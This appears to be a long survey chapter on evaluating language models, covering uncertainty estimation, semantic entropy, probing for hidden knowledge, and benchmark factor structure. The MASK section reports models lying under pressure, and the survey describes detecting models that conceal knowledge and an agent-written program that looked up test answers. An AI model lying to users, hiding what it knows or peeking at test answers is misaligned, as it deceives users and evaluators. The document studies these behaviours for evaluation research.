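The methods scored almost the same on accuracy, calibration and single predictions. When they had to predict ten labels together, adding prior functions to the ensemble cut its excess loss by a quarter, while a plain ensemble did hardly better than a single network.

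The researchers then tested the methods on a sequential task with 1,000 possible actions and 50,000 choices, leaving out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Methods with better joint predictions had lower regret. Single-prediction scores had no significant correlation with regret, but this is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because the scores barely differed between methods, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The experiment does show that methods with nearly the same single-prediction scores can differ greatly in their decisions.

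*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the testbed as a sanity check for methods, built from small, artificial tasks. The testbed is also hard to scale up directly, because ten random photographs usually have too little in common for one label to help predict another, whereas ten random points on a plane are often close enough. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) deals with this by choosing two inputs at random and testing joint predictions of many labels for that pair. With this technique, the testbed's main findings carried over to real data.

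### Bringing the idea to language models

A language model's next-token probabilities have the same limitation as the 50% for the two coins. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, addressed it by attaching a small extra network, called an epinet, to BERT. The epinet takes a random number as an additional input, and each random number produces a slightly different version of the model's predictions. Disagreement among the versions indicates epistemic uncertainty. One way to measure it is

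disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. For the fair coin, every version predicts a 50% chance of heads, so the average prediction and each individual prediction have 1 bit of entropy, and the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the trick coin, half of the versions predict heads with 100% probability and half predict tails with 100% probability. The average prediction is again 50%, with 1 bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

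The researchers used such measures to choose which examples BERT should learn from, and BERT matched ordinary training with half as many labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies an epinet-like method to human feedback, choosing the responses whose ratings would be most informative. It estimates that this approach could reduce the data needed a thousandfold compared with standard offline training. Part of that reduction comes from updating the model as feedback arrives, so it doesn't measure how good the uncertainty estimates are.

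Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts one answer, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If it already knows how experts would answer, seeing one reply should not change its prediction. For an answer y, the estimated variance of the true probability around the model's prediction is

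variance = p(y) × (p(y after seeing y) − p(y))

For heads on the fair coin, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the trick coin, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, the distance between the predicted 50% and the true probability, which is either 0 or 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this works if the model is calibrated on pairs. However, the method needs two independent answers to every training question, which ordinary text rarely provides. Their language experiment used synthetic data, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large chatbot.

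Other methods need only prompts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that first clarifies the question. If a model gives different populations for "Georgia", the evaluator can ask about the country and the US state separately. Any disagreement that remains suggests missing knowledge, while the rest was due to ambiguity. Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors (2024) put the model's earlier answers into the prompt and check whether they change the next one, much as one toss of the trick coin changes the prediction for the next. But a model may also repeat an answer because it tends to agree with whatever the prompt contains.

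### What disagreement between models leaves out

Developers can also train several copies of a model and compare them. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the result into two parts:

average avoidable loss of the copies = disagreement + avoidable loss of the pooled prediction

Avoidable loss is the part of the log-loss that a perfect predictor wouldn't have. The last term includes the errors that all the copies share, which comparing the copies can't reveal, so disagreement is an incomplete measure of missing knowledge. For example, if every copy learned that the trick coin was fair, they would all be wrong but agree perfectly.

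Both parts shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. For pairs of similarly sized Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 24% and the hidden part by about 47%. Disagreement should therefore capture a growing share of the missing knowledge in larger models. The exact share depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows precisely.

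Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that copies disagree less when they share more of their training before splitting. Methods that only vary a single finished model are likely to miss more, because the variants share all of that model's training.

### Semantic entropy

Most evaluators have one finished model and see only its answers. They can still ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation after grouping the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count:

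1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise implication, makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the Kiribati question ten times, and five answers mean 1999, three mean 1979 and two mean 1989. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits

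The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) if each gave a different year. The standard version weights the groups by token probabilities. This example instead uses the share of answers in each group, which also works when those probabilities aren't available.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made the method widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They took ten samples per question and tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biomedical questions and school mathematics. The method's average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.790. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687, and did worse when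 the test questions differed from its training questions.

Those models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral generation. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model about its own answer worked better in larger models, so the ranking of methods may have changed since. Semantic entropy is still a common point of comparison, for example in *LProp* (November 2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents.

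Grouping can also go wrong. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Kernel language entropy, a later variant in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), can treat answers as partly similar instead of forcing them into separate groups.

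A larger limitation is that semantic entropy doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model guessing the next toss might answer heads five times and tails five times for either coin, which gives an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The method works on trivia because each question has one right answer, so disagreement usually means that knowledge is missing. A prompt like "Name a river in France" has many right answers, so varied answers needn't mean that.

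### The same wrong answer every time

If a model answers 1979 to the Kiribati question ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model had answered 1999 every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. They say it isn't meant for consistent errors such as misconceptions learned from training data.

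*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUC was only 0.58, close to chance. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for semantic entropy because its questions target errors that people often make and models often learn.

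Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations must be a major source of error, because their method beat a classifier that could in principle detect other errors too. But the classifier may have been poor. The share of errors that are consistent also probably varies between models and subjects. An evaluator can estimate it by counting how often a model repeats its wrong answers on a marked benchmark when asked again, as with pass^k for right answers.

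### Testing against known probabilities

On an ordinary benchmark, each question has one recorded answer, so nobody knows the ideal confidence for it. Calibration error compares confidence with results only across groups of answers. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing three small worlds whose rules they know completely. A model reads a short memo and estimates the chance that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default, or that an AI worker has leaked a secret.

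The leak world is the simplest to calculate. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. The worker files a report under a random 16-letter code and, half the time, replaces one letter of the code with the secret. The type of report determines which position the secret takes, but the memo doesn't include this rule. The memo gives the code and a range of m letters that contains the secret.

If the relevant letter of the code lies outside that range, there was no leak. If it lies inside, it may be the secret or a coincidence. A leak would produce that particular letter with probability 1/m, and a random code would produce it with probability 1/26, so

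P(leak) = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

| What the memo reveals about the secret | P(leak) if the letter fits | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The exact letter | 96% | 98.1% |
| A range of four letters | 87% | 92.6% |
| A range of eight letters | 76% | 85.5% |

The accuracies also reflect the shorter range at the end of the alphabet. More skill can't improve them, because the memo doesn't contain the information needed. Someone who had watched the worker would have no such uncertainty, so what counts as chance depends on what the predictor can see.

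Dai and colleagues score an estimate by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability, which is the part of the expected log-loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. If the true probability is 76.5% and a model reports 95%, the divergence is 0.20. An estimate that matches the true probability scores 0, even when the outcome is close to a coin toss.

The comparison covered 16 models, each given 25 memos with known outcomes to learn from. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best estimates for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for leaks and defaults. Eight of the 16 were decision models, which return a probability instead of text. Decision models were generally cheaper, and they accounted for ten of the fourteen cases in which a model had no rival that was both cheaper and more accurate.

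More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, Jev, a decision model, improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, got worse, going from 0.199 to 0.411. Based on the published figures, a predictor that ignored the memos and always gave the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna with 50 examples. That predictor would also be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Luna may have treated chance variation in a few outcomes as a pattern, but Dai and colleagues don't test this explanation, and Luna's results varied a lot between runs.

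Knowing the true probabilities also helps detect scores that are too good. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write prediction programs, sometimes with access to the test answers. One program for the default world looked up the answers and got 100% right. Scored against the true probabilities, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%, below the 97.5% achievable from the memos, because the program had treated unlucky outcomes as if they were predictable. Another program, written without the answers, worked out the leak world's hidden rule from 50 memos and reached the best possible expected accuracy.

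The memos come from fixed templates, and the worlds test how well a model learns from examples, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from training. Each ProbabilityBench question also covers only one outcome. A model might report 50% because it has found the rule and the memo doesn't determine the outcome, or because it hasn't found the rule. If the true probability is 50%, the answer gets a perfect score either way. An evaluator could tell these cases apart by asking for the joint probability of several outcomes that depend on the same unknown rule, as with ten tosses of the trick coin.

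## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

When model A gave 1979 as the year Kiribati joined the United Nations, it may never have learned the date, or it may have learned the date but failed to recall it. It may also have recalled the correct year, 1999, and answered 1979 anyway, for instance because it was instructed to mislead. All three cases produce the same 0 in the response matrix. More training data could fix a missing fact, and time to reason may be enough to fix failed recall, but neither would help if the model had already recalled the correct year.

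### Early tests of stored facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank protocol behind much of the work that Fierro and colleagues discuss. LAMA scores a model by how highly it ranks the right word for the blank among all the words in a fixed vocabulary. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that this score is only a lower bound on what the model knows, because the model might have answered correctly if the prompt had been worded differently.

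Later tests compare whole statements. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes one such test, BEAR, which takes a true statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and adds false versions that name other countries. The model passes if it gives the true version the highest probability. This tests recognition rather than recall, since the model never has to produce the word "Afghanistan" itself.

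*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, tested two ways of having models estimate their own knowledge. In one, a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true, which the paper calls P(True). In the other, researchers train the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without considering any particular answer. Both worked fairly well, although P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. P(True) comes closer to testing knowledge of a fact, because a model can predict fairly well which questions it will get wrong without knowing any of the right answers.

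### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The procedure for each fact was as follows:

1. Give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model completes the sentence or answers a question about it, without reasoning first. If it is right in more than half of its attempts at either task, the fact counts as encoded.
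2. Ask four questions without the text. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model knows the fact only if it passes all four.
3. Ask the same four questions with reasoning turned on.
4. Ask multiple-choice versions, to test recognition.

The first three steps sort the facts into five groups:

| Group | With the text as a hint | Questions alone | Questions with reasoning |
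|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Pass | Pass | – |
| Recall with reasoning | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Recall failure | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Never encoded | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Worked out or guessed | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find what they have stored.

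The definitions create part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would seem to have encoded 99% of the facts and to know 66%, even though the hint made no difference. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The definitions also can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reverse ones.

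Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of these encoded facts. (The rule that a model must pass all four questions exaggerates this difference too.)

On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, and it was easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, since the models could recognise the answers. This is plausible, but a model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the other options, and wrong bands may be easier to rule out than wrong venues.

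The study covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so it does not show that leading models have stored 95% of the facts in a company's records or a local newspaper.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a model recall simple facts, such as where Oasis first played, which is surprising because such questions leave little to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and question set, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

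Sampling many answers can reveal facts that a model rarely produces, but it also makes a lucky guess more likely. Someone picking at random from 200 capitals 100 times has a 39% chance of naming the right one at least once. One of the two question sets therefore used only relations with a very large number of possible answers.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model apparently used the extra length for computation that does not show in the text.

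The filler never helped as much as real reasoning, which also helped by bringing up related facts. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off, it regained most of the improvement in pass@k. However, the model may invent some of the related facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

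A model that fails to recall a fact with reasoning turned on may still know it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that further training can improve their recall.

### Comparing what a model ranks with what it says

Recall tests depend on the model producing the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a method of scoring answers,

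K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The model has full knowledge by that method if K is 1. The definition averages K over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used one wording per question.

The researchers used three scores that need only the model's output probabilities. These were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The fourth score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. With activations h, the probe calculates

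P(answer is right) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Hidden knowledge, in this framework, means that the internal score gives a higher K than any of the external ones.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
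|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model counts as knowing the answer perfectly because the probe ranks every pair correctly, and this measure considers only the order. The probe still gives even the best candidate less than a 50% chance of being right, and it gives Volvo and BMW Group nearly the same score.

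The full experiment tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates if it hadn't come up. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external K, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a 40% gap could mean that the probe's K was 0.7 and the best external K was 0.5, not that 40% of the facts were hidden.

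For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no version of the correct answer had come up and that its probability was below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the published counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the correct one first.

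This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it.

### Saying one thing when asked and another under pressure

A model may also recall an answer and state something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by asking about the same fact in two ways. A neutral question, repeated to check for consistency, establishes what the model believes. A pressure prompt then gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. Other prompts, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or encourage it to defend one of its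 own earlier false statements.

The benchmark calls a model accurate if its neutral answer is true, and honest if it doesn't contradict that answer under pressure. The Kiribati question shows that these are separate:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999 | Yes | Yes |
| 1999 | 1979 | Yes | No |
| 1979 | 1979 | No | Yes |
| 1979 | 1999 | No | No |

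In the last row, the model lies by saying something true.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are now far behind the best, so the method matters more than the rates. Most of the lies do seem to contradict the model's own beliefs. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its previous statement was true, its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

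Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty comparison favors smaller models, because the main score counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief to contradict, and smaller models gave consistent answers less often. Leaving out the cases without a consistent belief would make the comparison fairer.

The method also assumes that the model is truthful when asked neutrally. If it hides a fact even then, the concealment looks like ignorance. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish the two. It collects possible answers, places each one after the question, and uses the model's activations to estimate how strongly the model recognises it. Strong recognition of one answer suggests concealment, and weak recognition of all of them suggests ignorance. This worked both for a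 model instructed to hide its knowledge and for one trained to do so. A firmly held misconception would presumably also produce strong recognition.

A model can also leave an answer unstated without any deception. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

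But the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in its output probabilities separated valid from invalid conclusions nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89. The model always preferred "yes", but more strongly for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their cut-off explanation can't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and a constant preference for "yes" doesn't change the ranking.

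### What has the probe learned?

The main objection to probes is that they may detect something that usually accompanies a true answer, rather than the truth of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

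For Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting errors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answer had no strong link to the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the wrong answer came from an association like Obama and Chicago. The activations seemed to show whether the model was recalling something about the subject, but not whether what it recalled was right.

Control tasks, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), test how well a probe can do by memorising labels. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. To check, the researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If the scores are 95% and 90%, selectivity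 is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of the probe's success.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far, in the case of truth, when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a model represents the property being probed. Wrong answers are correlated with how obscure a question is, but random labels are not. A probe that detected only obscurity would therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, which would give it high selectivity.

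Other baselines control for such correlates more directly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only if it beats a classifier given the question's year, topic, length and keywords. Otherwise the probe might just be detecting a mention of 2025, when the model's training had already ended.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared how well probes predict whether a model will answer correctly when they use its own activations and when they use a different model's. The two did about equally well, largely because models tend to fail on the same questions. Where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. So models seem to hold some private information about whether they know a fact, but much less than the raw success of probes suggests.

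*Inside-Out* avoids the problem of varying question difficulty by ranking answers to the same question, but it is less well protected against clues in the answers. Every right answer in the probe's training data matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model at a setting that makes its output more random. The probe may have partly learned to recognise the style of database entries, which would favour the correct answers that the researchers added. Such clues can matter, since Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer text could match or beat probes on ordinary question answering.

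Testing a probe on new subject matter is a further check, because a superficial clue is less likely to carry over. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA lost 25 points on average on other data sets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), probes transferred better between five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. But they were close to chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). Probes trained on all the kinds together performed well again, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a model has no general representation of truth.

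Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations and observing the output. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse. A probe can therefore detect a general truth signal that the model may not use when it answers. Cheang and colleagues' interventions support the objection, because disrupting the model's representation of the subject affected true answers and association-driven errors in much the same way.

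These replies make it hard to dismiss every probe result as an artefact, but they don't establish the 40% gap. The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on the same four relations it was tested on. Training it on three, testing it on the fourth, and comparing it with a classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much of the gap remains. Behavioural evidence is easier to interpret, because a model that names the Boardwalk after a few seconds of reasoning has produced the fact itself, and nobody needs to decide what a probe has learned. Behavioural tests also work for models whose developers keep the activations private.

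## When one score is enough and when a profile adds information

Even if an evaluator published a skill profile, repeated runs, a net score and calibration figures for every model, most readers would still look at one number. There is good evidence that they can learn a lot from it, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated the rank correlation for each pair, using the models that had taken both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category. Some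 of these correlations are rough, since a pair needed only five models in common.

### One general factor

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, builds weighted sums of the scores, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

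Suppose k benchmarks have scores on a common scale, and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component then captures this share of the variation:

share = r + (1 − r) / k

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in standardized scores. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, each component explains 10%.

Spearman's *g*, the general factor in human intelligence testing, comes from the same pattern in people's test results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies component analysis to 39 models and 14 benchmarks and points out that "general intelligence" in this sense describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of models could have a strong general factor even if all of them were very bad at most tasks. Early studies of language models found different numbers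 of factors. In 2023, Burnell and co-authors found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. It favoured models good at operating computers and working as agents but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

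The other half of the variation may include real skills as well as noise. A skill that only one benchmark tests would end up there, because a component is large only when several benchmarks vary together. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using scores from the most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything they do, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers all work on because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for unusual tasks, because if developers improve each ability separately, a high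 overall score is a poor predictor of performance on a task that none of them has trained for.

### From a factor to an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts general capability on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the two-parameter model from item response theory, with each benchmark as an item and its slope as the item's discrimination. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The effect of a five-point gain on the expected score depends on the benchmark. Going from 145 to 150 raises it from 49% to 59% on WeirdML but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steeper slope.

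The index can compare models from different years even when no single benchmark suits both, because benchmarks that share some models link the rest together. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for as long, and the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. A table of models released up to mid-2026 gives these values:

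| Model | Index | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6 to 165.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |

The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is far larger than the uncertainty. The top four models' intervals overlap so much that their order is doubtful, although some of the uncertainty may affect all four in the same way and so matter less when comparing them.

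### Why the choice of models matters

The general factor is larger when the models compared differ widely in ability. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon tests, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

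A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model's result on each benchmark is its general ability plus a separate strength on that benchmark. If the separate strengths are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, and general ability has a standard deviation of G, the correlation between two benchmarks is

G² / (G² + 1)

For a mixed group of models with G = 2, the correlation is 0.80. For a group of similar models with G = 0.5, it is 0.20, even though the separate strengths are just as large. Someone choosing between five leading models is closer to the second case, where the overall score is a much poorer guide to any one task.

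### How noisy subscores are

The obvious remedy is to look at the scores for separate subjects. Most benchmarks offer some breakdown of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 363 of 454 entries had subscores and 91 did not. But a subscore uses only some of the items, so it is noisier than the total. If the items are a random sample of the questions one could ask, the 95% margin of error for a model with accuracy p on n items is about

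±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% correct, this is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items, 9 points for 100 and 20 points for 20.

Noise looks even more like a profile when there are several subscores. Suppose a benchmark covers eight subjects with 20 questions each, and a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. The gap between its best and worst subscores will average about 29 percentage points. A chart of the results would seem to show clear strengths and weaknesses, even though the model is equally good at all eight subjects.

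### When a subscore is worth reporting

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) gives educational testers a rule that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average a test-taker would get over many equivalent tests.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the rule with an American examination for primary-school teachers. It has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An invented candidate, Mary, gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and a total of 75, where the average is 78.6. The mathematics subscore has a reliability of 0.85, which means that 85% of its variation between candidates reflects real differences. The best estimate from the subscore alone moves Mary's result towards the average accordingly:

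19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

The total gives a very different estimate, because Mary's total is only slightly below average:

19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The constant 0.31 is calculated from the reliabilities, spreads and correlations of the scores. Haberman's rule compares how well the two methods work across all candidates. The table shows the share of the variation in true subscores that each method accounts for.

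| Subject | Using the subscore | Using the total | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. The total predicts science ability better than the science questions do because it covers four times as many questions, and people who are good at the other subjects tend to be good at science. Combining the subject score with the total gives the best prediction in every subject, and gives Mary an estimate of 14.4 in mathematics.

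Sinharay and colleagues also split the examination into three short forms with ten mathematics and ten science questions each. On the first form, 384 candidates did well in mathematics and badly in science. On each of the other forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Of 373 candidates with the opposite pattern, only about half scored higher in science on another form. Advice based on ten questions per subject would often have led candidates to study the wrong subject.

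Of 25 real examinations that Sinharay reviewed in 2010, 16 had no subscore that passed the rule. Simulations suggested that a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for noise. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

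The correlation is again corrected for noise. A value above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. The subscore needs a reliability of at least 0.63 when the correlation is 0.7, and at least 0.89 when it is 0.9.

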